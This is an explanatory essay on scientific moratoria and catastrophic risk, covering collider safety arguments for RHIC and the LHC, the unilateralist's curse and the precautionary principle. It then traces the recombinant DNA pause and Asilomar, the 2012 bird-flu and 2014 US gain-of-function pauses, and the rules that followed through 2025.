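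As for calculations, studies of hospitals suggest that staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic than nurses and doctors and have more time to check it, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude better. They think one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess.

Their own argument could also be wrong, as they admit. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the report's figure of one in a billion is right, and a 10 per cent chance that the correct figure is one in a million, the average is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

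Small probabilities can still be meaningful. People run lotteries successfully because they can calculate odds of less than one in a million, but they can do this because they know the mechanism that picks the winner. Physicists build colliders partly to find out what will happen, so the odds of a disaster are harder to calculate.

### The fears about RHIC

In 1999, the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC would produce strangelets. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a study of the legal fight over colliders, he also called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". The press nevertheless began to ask whether the machine was safe. That autumn, Brookhaven National Laboratory, where RHIC is located, published a review by four physicists, including Wilczek.

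In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three ways the collider might destroy the Earth. They dismissed a black hole because the relevant quantities were "absurdly small". The second possibility was that empty space is not in its lowest energy state, and that a violent collision could start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would expand at the speed of light. The third was a runaway strangelet. For that to happen, large strangelets would have to be stable, medium-sized ones would have to last long enough to grow, strangelets would need a negative charge to attract atomic nuclei, and the collider would have to make them.

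The physicists' main reply to the last two fears was the cosmic-ray argument. Cosmic rays are particles that cross space at enormous speed. They have been striking the Moon for billions of years, in far more collisions than Brookhaven could ever produce and often with more energy than any collider can reach. If such collisions could set off a disaster, one would already have done so, yet the Moon is still there. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require a complete theory of strangelets.

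However, cosmic ray collisions with the Moon differ from those at Brookhaven. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it creates flies on at high speed and may pass through the Moon without reacting. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave debris that is almost at rest. To account for this difference, Dar, De Rujula and Heinz considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets these collisions made, new stars would absorb them, and the stars would explode. Astronomers know roughly how often stars explode, and that rate limits how many dangerous strangelets there can be.

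This reasoning takes about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step gives a total chance of error of about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the risk the physicists derived, which was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. They add that different versions of the physicists' paper misstated the risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* mentions two such bounds and quotes the claim that, on one of them, "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". If the risk were as high as 2 in a billion a year, running the collider for that long would carry a 63 per cent chance of disaster.

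The physicist Adrian Kent looked for gaps in the astronomical evidence in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. The evidence depends on assumptions about how fast strangelets move and how they react with nuclei, and it could fail if strangelets had just the wrong properties. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in a later version of their review. But Kent also noted that these gaps do not affect the theoretical arguments, which convince most physicists that negatively charged strangelets do not exist and that RHIC could not make them if they did.

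In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another flaw in the argument that it was safe. We could not be here to observe anything unless our planet had survived, however rare survival was, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that such collisions are safe. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using a model of when planets formed, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. RHIC had been operating on a flawed safety argument, but correcting the flaw revealed no danger. Both facts matter when estimating the chance that a flaw like this means real danger.

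### The LHC and the courts

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, raised more concern about black holes. Physicists expected any black holes it made to evaporate immediately by Hawking radiation. But nobody had observed Hawking radiation, and two physicists had proposed using colliders to test whether it exists. Critics asked whether a safety case should assume the result of such a test.

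Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, first gave several theoretical reasons why any tiny black holes made in a particle collider should decay. If they are stable instead, cosmic rays must have made them too, and any that kept an electric charge would have stopped inside the Earth long ago without destroying it. Only stable black holes that quickly lost their charge could be dangerous. Cosmic rays would also drive these into white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Any type that could swallow the Earth before the Sun died would have destroyed such stars much sooner, but astronomers can see old ones.

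This layered argument is stronger than a single calculation because the later layers still hold if the first fails. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk and published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. A number that small adds almost nothing to the total risk in Ord and colleagues' formula. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so the total would hardly change if the figure were 10⁻²⁰.

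Ord and colleagues considered how reliable the safety argument for the LHC would have to be. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, the probability of a disaster that killed all 6.5 billion people on Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument has a one in ten thousand chance of being seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume the chance was that low without further argument, and wanted experts from outside physics to study the question.

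Physicists can reply that a mistake in a safety report doesn't create a dangerous particle. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* lists five unlikely conditions that would still all have to hold for a strangelet disaster to happen. If each had a one in ten chance given the others, which is a pessimistic assumption, the chance of disaster would be one in 100,000, far below the limit of 0.15 per cent. These numbers are also made up, but they show that the limit is not hard to meet. Ord and colleagues argue convincingly for more review, but their claim that the risk was unacceptable depends on a number nobody knows.

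Walter Wagner, who had earlier tried to stop RHIC, and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii in 2008 to block American participation in the LHC. The judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the collider was safe, because she found that the US contribution to a European machine was not the kind of major federal action that requires an environmental review. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, partly because an order against the US government wouldn't have stopped CERN. The European Court of Human Rights had also refused to issue an emergency order. This left the decision with CERN, which wanted to run the experiment and whose scientific advisers had told it there was no danger.

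A short pause for another review would have been easy to justify on option value, since it could have uncovered a mistake. A long moratorium on all colliders would have been harder to defend, because running the smaller collider, RHIC, produced evidence about the safety of the larger one. In its *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), CERN's LHC Safety Assessment Group relied partly on RHIC data, which showed that the particles produced there fitted simple thermodynamic models in which strangelets are unlikely to form.

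The Large Hadron Collider began colliding particles in 2009. Its record since then is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even a machine with a one in ten thousand annual risk of ending human life would very probably have run this long without doing so, and no one would have survived to record a disaster.

### When the most optimistic actor decides

Although no one could build a large collider alone, many people may soon be able to release an altered organism or launch a capsule of spores. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that such acts will happen too often even if everyone involved means well.

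In their model, each actor estimates how good or bad an initiative would be for everyone, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors. If each of N actors independently has a probability p of mistaking a harmful initiative for a good one, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each actor independently has a 10 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent with five actors and 88 per cent with twenty. The actors may be right on average, but the most optimistic one decides for all. A similar effect occurs in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. In 1859, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but the grazier Thomas Austin, who said that a few could do little harm, was the one who did.

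The 88 per cent figure assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent. Twenty laboratories whose scientists read the same journals will share many mistakes, and if their judgements always agreed, the probability would remain at 10 per cent. For most real groups, it would be between 10 and 88 per cent.

Actors can protect themselves from the curse by requiring stronger evidence when others could also act. In one version of the model, initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, and errors in estimating their value are as large as the real differences in value. Two actors should then each require an estimate at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and four should each require one standard deviation. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that agents who reason this way largely escape the curse. This is true in the model, but Bostrom and colleagues doubt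 that humans can do the calculation in practice. They suggest letting the group decide, for instance by majority vote. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though it wouldn't produce especially good decisions. A collective moratorium also removes the bias, as long as everyone who could act respects it.

The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can veto an initiative, because the most pessimistic member then decides. Suppose twenty countries must all agree to end a moratorium, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly believing that a safe activity is dangerous. There is then an 88 per cent chance that at least one will block the activity. Requiring unanimity to end a moratorium thus replaces a bias towards action with an equally strong bias towards delay.

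*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, argues from cases like Daniel Ellsberg's that lone dissenters usually do good. Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak, but many people now admire him for it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle, but they reply that people may remember the successes better, and that dissenters used to face pressure to conform, which offset the curse. Scientists now win prizes for being first, so that pressure may have weakened.

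Neither side has counted the cases systematically. A count would not settle the matter for planetary risks, because it could include only unilateral acts that humanity survived.

### The case against waiting

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that humanity loses the potential for at least a hundred trillion human lives for every second it delays settling the surrounding galaxies, because stars are burning fuel that could support life. A utilitarian might conclude that technology must advance as fast as possible.

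Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than one per cent of what they offer, while extinction would lose all of it. He estimated that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. The loss of reachable planets is small for a similar reason, although it looks large.

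This trade is worthwhile only if the delay reduces the risk, and only for those who count possible future people. Someone who cares only about people now alive sees no value in a galaxy settled in ten million years, and may lose a cure that a faster programme would have found. She could still favour a moratorium, since a catastrophe would kill her too, but she would want it to be short.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to the precautionary principle, which underlies many calls for a halt. The principle has a weak version and a strong one. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, is stronger and puts the burden of proof on the proponent of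 an activity. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out that the strong version also isn't limited to serious or irreversible harm.

Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance. Regulating a drug creates risks for patients who would have benefited, and leaving it unregulated creates risks for those it harms, so a principle that forbids every risky step forbids both. In his view, it seems useful only because people notice some risks and ignore the rest. They mind losses more than missed gains, think of nature as benign, and focus on how bad an outcome would be rather than how likely it is.

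The strength of Sunstein's objection to a moratorium depends on what the halt itself would put at risk. Stopping research on dangerous viruses might delay a vaccine, and leaving the climate to warm is dangerous in itself, so in these cases there are grave risks on both sides. Postponing a collider delays discoveries in physics, but it is hard to see how that could threaten the planet.

Sunstein (2006) also proposed a narrower principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. It would have regulators buy an "option" to prevent irreversible harm later when they don't know how large or likely it is, and take special precautions against catastrophe. Society buys the option by giving up the benefits of acting now, so the principle can recommend going ahead when waiting would sacrifice too much. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* argues that when no probabilities are available, eliminating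 the worst case may be a mistake if doing so is very costly, creates new risks or gives up large benefits, which the article calls "miracles".

Another worry is that people could justify banning anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens harm so vast that even a tiny chance he is telling the truth seems reason enough to hand it over. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues that the bar for heeding a warning should fall as the possible harm rises, considers this objection to its own argument. It replies that the objection is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny, but that reply doesn't apply to colliders, where the claimed probabilities are tiny.

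Ord and colleagues argue more generally that a risk with no plausible mechanism is cancelled by an equal risk from doing the opposite. We can't completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, but *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Strangelets, unlike pencils, deserved a review because they had a proposed mechanism.

Mechanisms are easy to invent, though, so this answer needs a limit on what counts as plausible. It also matters whose lives are counted. A one in a trillion chance of killing 6.5 billion people amounts to 0.0065 expected deaths, which almost any benefit would outweigh. Add 10³⁰ future people, and the same chance amounts to a billion billion expected deaths, enough to rule out nearly every experiment that could conceivably cause disaster. Anyone who counts future people must also count those who might owe their lives to the experiment, and nobody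 can estimate either total well enough to compare them.

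## What happened when biologists paused their own experiments?

Biologists have twice paused some of their own research because people feared it might cause an epidemic. In 1974 they paused work on recombinant DNA, which led within two years to safety rules that most researchers accepted. In 2012 they paused work on bird flu viruses, which began a dispute that has lasted more than a decade.

In June 1971, Robert Pollack was teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York when he heard about an experiment that the biochemist Paul Berg was planning at Stanford University. Berg's group wanted to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack feared the bacteria might spread cancer to people and phoned Berg to object. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg was indignant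 but backed away from the experiment. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives a different version, in which Berg had never meant to put the virus into bacteria but stopped because he couldn't be certain his staff were safe.

Pollack also drafted a letter to *Nature* and *Science* with his colleague Joseph Sambrook. They never sent it because they feared that James Watson, the laboratory's director, would retaliate. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) includes an extract. Pollack and Sambrook wanted scientists to ask whether an experiment needed to be done, not only whether it could be. They had in mind cloning, in vitro fertilisation and gene therapy as well as viruses. When biologists went public three years later, they left out most of these concerns.

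Europeans were worried too. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where Berg lectured on his work, then argued over beer with about eighty people until around midnight about the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering.

Berg made his first hybrid molecule in 1972 through a series of difficult steps. Concern about the technique became urgent a year later, when Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much simpler method. Berg started getting calls from scientists who wanted his materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment". When he asked about the risks, many callers hadn't thought about them. In June 1973, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem, and the Academy turned to Berg.

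### What the Berg letter suspended

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The eleven signatories included Cohen, Boyer and Watson, so the technique's inventors were asking others to limit their use of it.

The first type of experiment would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. It also included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics. The second type would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or other cells. The signatories gave a milder warning about a third group of experiments, which would join ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA. Under this warning, scientists could go ahead with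 the experiments but should not undertake them lightly.

This narrow scope did not affect most of molecular biology, and researchers could usually tell whether a planned experiment fell under it. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the moratorium would delay, and perhaps prevent, some worthwhile science.

The signatories said the moratorium could end once scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate methods to stop the molecules from spreading. The second condition would allow the experiments to resume without proof that they were harmless. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines. They called for an international meeting early the next year, so scientists knew roughly when the moratorium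 would come up for a decision.

Some researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, but Herzog and Parson report that all of them complied. David Baltimore, one of the signatories, put aside his plans to use the technique on polio. Compliance was easier because few laboratories could do the work and most of those in the United States depended on the NIH for money.

### The meeting at Asilomar

About 150 scientists from some fifteen countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, along with a few lawyers and sixteen journalists. Three working groups had prepared assessments of the hazards from plasmids (small loops of bacterial DNA), animal viruses and the DNA of more complex organisms, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

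The scientists could not agree on how dangerous the experiments were, because nobody had the data. Watson regretted signing the letter and wanted to lift the moratorium with or without guidelines. On the last evening, the lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable if someone got hurt. Berg later said that this "put the fear of God into the audience". One of the lawyers, Alex Capron, also told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh the risks of experiments against the benefits, because that was a decision for society.

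The organisers stayed up late to write a proposal, and nearly everyone accepted it the next morning. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work resume under safeguards. It recommended that the moratorium continue only for experiments with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, experiments with toxin genes, and large-scale work (more than 10 litres of culture) that could make harmful products.

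### Matching containment to risk

The proposal rested on the principle that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The organisers sorted experiments into four levels.

| Estimated risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and small | Laboratory coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Creates new organisms that are unlikely to be more harmful | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
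| Moderate | Might create an agent that causes significant disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, inward air flow, weakened host organisms |
| High | Could create a severe danger to staff or the public | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested hosts |

The scientists were divided over how likely a disaster was and couldn't estimate the probability, but they could proceed by ranking experiments by risk, which takes much less knowledge. They could agree, for example, that putting a tumour virus gene into a bacterium was more worrying than swapping genes between bacteria that already exchange them in nature. If a ranking turned out to be wrong, they could move the experiment up or down a level without reopening the debate.

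Laboratories already used most of the physical precautions for infectious diseases. The new idea was biological containment, which meant using bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Under the rules the NIH later adopted, one class of weakened *E. coli* had to be so fragile that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside. Suppose an accident released a million of them. The expected number of survivors would be

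1,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 0.01.

The two kinds of containment therefore multiply each other's effect, because physical barriers reduce the number of bacteria that escape and biological ones reduce the number that survive. This calculation is too simple in one way, since a dying bacterium might pass its DNA to a hardier one. So Berg and colleagues also wanted DNA carriers that could not move between bacteria, and they insisted that researchers test the weakened organisms before relying on them.

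Biological containment also gave researchers a reason to do safety work, because a laboratory with a well-tested weakened strain could do some experiments with less expensive physical precautions. Participants at Asilomar agreed to share improved strains freely. The moratorium did not delay the development of these strains, since weakening a bacterium was not among the suspended experiments.

### From guidelines to exemptions

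The NIH committee first met the day after Asilomar. It took more than a year to produce binding rules, partly because Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, insisted on public hearings. On 23 June 1976, NIH (1976) announced guidelines that applied immediately to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. They prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest one of four levels of physical containment and one of three levels of biological containment. Other federal agencies also adopted them. Private companies didn't have to follow them, but most did, partly to avoid stricter rules.

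Stricter regulation seemed likely in 1977, when members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA, but none became law. One proposal included fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment, and another would have created a national commission with a majority of non-scientists.

In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. Its review board included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who ran a heating oil business, and none of the members had known anything about recombinant DNA. Over several months, they heard at least 75 hours of testimony and recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. Berg had raced around the country to prevent such local interventions. These ordinary citizens reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists,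 and their decision had a legitimacy that Asilomar's lacked.

The NIH soon began to relax its rules. At a workshop in 1977, experts agreed that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. By February 1978, Berg could count more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. Even so, the NIH did not finish revising the guidelines until December of that year.

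The revision lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the safest. It also let anyone propose further changes, which the NIH would publish for comment and the committee would discuss in public before voting. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, reports that officials then modified the guidelines about every three months. The committee grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

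The biggest relaxation came in July 1981, when the NIH exempted research with K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies. Baltimore and a colleague had by then proposed making the remaining rules voluntary. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that the committee rejected the idea by 17 votes to 3 in February 1982. Johnson and Talbot, who both wrote at the time, confirm that the guidelines still bound every institution with NIH funding, although Distillations states that they became non-mandatory in 1981.

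### Did the insiders leave out the hard questions?

Critics of Asilomar mainly object that the organisers limited the agenda to how to do the experiments safely and left out whether anyone should do them. Janet Mertz, the student in Berg's laboratory who had told Pollack about the SV40 experiment, was worried about eugenics. In a televised debate with Berg in 1977, the MIT biologist Ethan Signer argued that the real issue was whether scientists should do such work at all, not safety. An article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society says Asilomar focused on "the means, not the ends".

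The Asilomar agreement also left out weapons. People there feared biological warfare, but the safety levels they agreed on could only prevent accidents. A laboratory could follow every precaution and still make a dangerous microbe on purpose. In June 1982, the NIH committee voted against adding a prohibition on weapons work to the guidelines, because it thought the international convention of 1972 already covered recombinant DNA. That reading was reasonable, but the Soviet Union, which had also signed the convention, was secretly running a large weapons programme.

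The insiders also had something to gain. They were asking to regulate themselves when others might have done it for them, and the technique soon became valuable. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and its value doubled immediately when it went public in October 1980.

The narrow agenda had advantages, however. If the scientists at Asilomar had needed to agree on human genetic engineering first, they would probably not have agreed on laboratory safety either. They were experts on the survival of bacteria and had no special authority on eugenics. Capron's objection is stronger, because even judging safety involves deciding how much risk other people should bear. The organisers could have answered it by inviting more of those people, which the NIH began to do only afterwards.

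Defenders of the moratorium point to its speed and its results. Only seven months passed between the letter and Asilomar, and the first rules were strict enough that the NIH could relax them later without an accident. According to Talbot, scientists in thousands of laboratories had made millions of clones by 1983, and nobody had demonstrated a hazard. Herzog and Parson found that this was still true of laboratory research in 2016.

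The experiments' clean safety record supports the decision to resume more than it supports the original moratorium. If the experiments were never dangerous, the precautions prevented nothing. Watson took this view and called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", but he was judging it by what scientists learned later. In 1974, nobody knew whether a tumour virus gene would make a gut bacterium dangerous, and scientists could begin finding out with a delay of only seven months.

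### Asilomar fifty years later

In February 2025, about 300 people met at Asilomar for a conference on the legacy of the 1975 meeting. The organisers deliberately invited many young researchers and added topics that their predecessors had left out. According to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*, these included biological weapons, pathogen research, artificial intelligence and the release of engineered organisms outside the laboratory. Mirror bacteria, which did not come up in 1975, were another concern.

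In his opening address, the historian Luis Campos, the lead architect of the conference, described three competing accounts of the first meeting. In one, Asilomar is a model of responsible self-government. In another, it needlessly disrupted research. In the third, it was an elitist meeting that shut out people with a stake in the outcome. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* summarises the three accounts.

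The third account had prominent support that year. An essay excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that self-regulation may have protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but ultimately led to "reactive distrust". This is plausible but hard to test, because the public also distrusts technologies that scientists never tried to self-regulate, and an outside regulator might have caused as much resentment.

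Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public (2025) that he had come to believe researchers shouldn't be the only ones with a say. He also found it hard to imagine a repeat of the 1975 meeting, because very few people could do the work then, while today the tools are cheap and widely available. A promise between laboratories can cover almost everyone who matters when only a few dozen are involved, but not when there are thousands.

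Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) treats the first meeting as a performance in which scientists took responsibility by talking about it in front of witnesses. This helps explain why the journalists mattered, since researchers who had publicly promised to be careful would have been embarrassed to break their word. But a public promise can also invite suspicion if the audience thinks it is meant only to reassure them, as happened with bird flu.

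### The bird flu pause of 2012

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it seldom spreads between people. In 2011, researchers in Wisconsin and the Netherlands announced that they had modified it so that it could spread between mammals. They argued that this would help the world recognise and prepare for a pandemic. Critics replied that the research might cause one, or that terrorists might copy it. The American and Dutch governments at first tried to limit publication, but both studies appeared in 2012.

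In January 2012, thirty-nine leading influenza researchers announced a voluntary sixty-day moratorium on such work. They extended it indefinitely as the controversy continued. The work is a type of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities.

The influenza researchers said their moratorium would give them time to explain the benefits of their work and describe the precautions they already took, while governments reviewed their policies. Berg and his co-signatories had wanted time to find out how dangerous their own experiments were. Herzog and Parson conclude that the influenza researchers saw the main problem as unfounded fear, and used the moratorium to teach the public while keeping control.

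The researchers attended several safety meetings, including a two-day international workshop at the NIH. In early 2013, they announced they would resume work in countries that had approved guidelines. Most countries, including the United States, had not yet adopted specific rules, and nobody had completed the risk assessment the NIH had called for. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson complained that many of his colleagues had spent the time on "an academic exercise of self-justification". A former president of the Royal Society thought lifting the moratorium was probably more dangerous than keeping it.

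Pollack and Cobb object that this pause, like Asilomar, dealt only with technical safety and never challenged the legitimacy of the research. That is true of both, but the omission mattered more in 2012. A scientist at Asilomar could say that an experiment was worth doing if he could do it safely, whereas the main question about H5N1 was whether the knowledge was worth having if getting it meant creating a virus that could start a pandemic.

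### The US funding pause of 2014

The researchers' assurances looked weaker after accidents in American government laboratories. In 2014, as many as 84 workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax after a laboratory sent out samples by mistake. Another CDC laboratory contaminated a flu sample with H5N1 and shipped it to another facility. According to Pollack and Cobb, American laboratories that handled the most dangerous pathogens were already reporting more than two possible releases or losses a week in 2012. Most such reports involve no infection, but they cast doubt on the claim that the risks were under control.

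In October 2014, the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. The administration also asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily. The law professor Hank Greely observes in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* that the government made this decision, not the field.

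During the pause, researchers could still test viruses found in nature, unless they expected the tests to make a virus more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause affected about two dozen projects, and the NIH eventually let about half of them go ahead, including work on MERS, which was then causing outbreaks. These exceptions addressed one of the strongest objections, that the pause would obstruct research on vaccines and current epidemics. They also showed that officials had at first defined the pause too broadly, or at least too vaguely, as Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall had complained in 2014.

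The pause also covered only U.S. government funding for research on three groups of viruses. It did not apply when Canadian scientists reconstructed the horsepox virus, a close relative of smallpox, in 2016.

The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy after broad deliberation. Officials expected this to take about a year, but it took more than three. In January 2017 the White House issued guidance on what a review system should contain, and Pollack and Cobb date the end of the pause to that month. But the NIH resumed funding only on 19 December 2017, when its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services, adopted such a system.

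### The rules since 2017

Under the 2017 system, often called P3CO, a funding agency had to refer a proposal to the department if the work was likely to create or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This meant a pathogen that had been made more transmissible or more virulent and could probably spread widely among people and make many of them seriously ill. Experts from several fields then considered whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, whether the laboratory could handle the work and whether the project was ethically justifiable. The funding agency made the final decision.

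This review went further than Asilomar because the reviewers had to ask whether a project was worth doing. But they saw only a handful of proposals in the first few years. Surveillance and vaccine development were exempt, and the funding agency decided which other projects to refer. Officials kept the reviewers' names and reasoning confidential. After covid-19 appeared, people argued bitterly over whether the NIH should have referred coronavirus research it had partly funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The NIH maintained that the work did not meet the definition. Scientists still disagree about where the pandemic came from, but the argument itself damaged trust in the system.

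In May 2024, the White House published a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. It combined the pandemic rules with older ones on dual-use research, which is legitimate work that someone could misuse to cause harm. The policy covered a longer list of microbes and toxins. Researchers and their institutions would have to identify risky projects themselves and agree on a plan to reduce the risk. The most dangerous category would still need a review by the federal department funding it.

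On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. It directed agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran. Agencies also had to suspend federally funded research of this kind elsewhere, at least until a new policy was complete. The definition covered infectious agents and toxins in general, whereas the 2014 pause had named three groups of viruses. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The NIH then suspended dozens of projects, some of them on tuberculosis.

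The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. The order sets no end date for the suspension, so the suspension remains in force in late 2026 unless the government has completed the new policy or withdrawn the order. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal money, which none of the earlier rules had controlled. Few other countries have rules that could serve as a model. Pollack and Cobb put the share that regulate dual-use research at 5 per cent.

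### Why only one dispute ended

The table compares the moratoria by design. "Enhancing" means making a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Bird flu, 2012 | US funding pause, 2014 | Executive order, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Two types of experiment | Enhancing H5N1 | Enhancing influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Enhancing a wide range of agents and toxins |
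| Who adopted it | Researchers in the field | Researchers in the field | US government | US president |
| Who had to comply | All researchers, by persuasion | The researchers who joined | Laboratories with federal funding | Laboratories with federal funding |
| Termination condition | Better evaluation or containment, with a meeting early in 1975 | Sixty days, then no fixed end | A new federal policy | A new federal policy |
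| What followed | Partial resumption after seven months, then guidelines | Resumption after about a year, with few new rules | Case-by-case review after three years | No new policy by the September 2025 deadline |

Part of the difference lies in what the researchers were studying. Recombinant DNA researchers feared creating dangerous bacteria by accident while studying something else, so they could switch to a weakened strain and still do most of their experiments. Influenza researchers often wanted to study the dangerous ability itself. They could sometimes work with a harmless relative or an incomplete virus, but critics could then question whether the results applied to the real virus. So they had to rely mostly on physical barriers and careful staff, which had failed at the CDC.

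Experience also provided more evidence about the risks of recombinant DNA than about those of modified flu viruses. If n independent experiments have caused no accident, a standard statistical rule gives an upper limit, with 95 per cent confidence, of about 3/n for the chance of an accident in each one. A million safe experiments therefore put the chance below about 3 in a million, while two dozen safe projects would show only that it was below about 12 per cent. Even 3 in a million would be too high to accept if each accident could cause a pandemic, so the direct evidence that K-12 was harmless mattered more than the long record. Nobody could offer similar evidence about a flu virus designed to be more transmissible.

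Another problem was deciding which experiments to cover. The Berg letter described experiments by what went into them, such as a resistance gene or the DNA of an animal virus. The funding pause and the rules that followed depended on what an experiment was likely to produce. This is closer to what people care about, but someone has to predict the result, and the scientist who does so usually wants the experiment to go ahead. The argument over Wuhan was largely about whether someone should have foreseen a result.

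Herzog and Parson blame the failure of the 2012 pause on the insiders who ran it. In 2016, they expected the funding pause to end once officials had finished the assessment and the new controls. It did, much later than planned, but the pause still failed Herzog and Parson's test of legitimacy. Three successive administrations have now found it necessary to rewrite the rules.

This confirms Herzog and Parson's warning that a pause that only reassures people can provoke a stricter one. But it also suggests that they put too much weight on who was in charge. Outsiders imposed the 2014 pause, held public meetings and commissioned a long risk assessment, and the dispute reopened anyway. They partly anticipated this when they cautioned that even the critics trusted numerical risk assessments too much, since these capture human error and deliberate misuse poorly.

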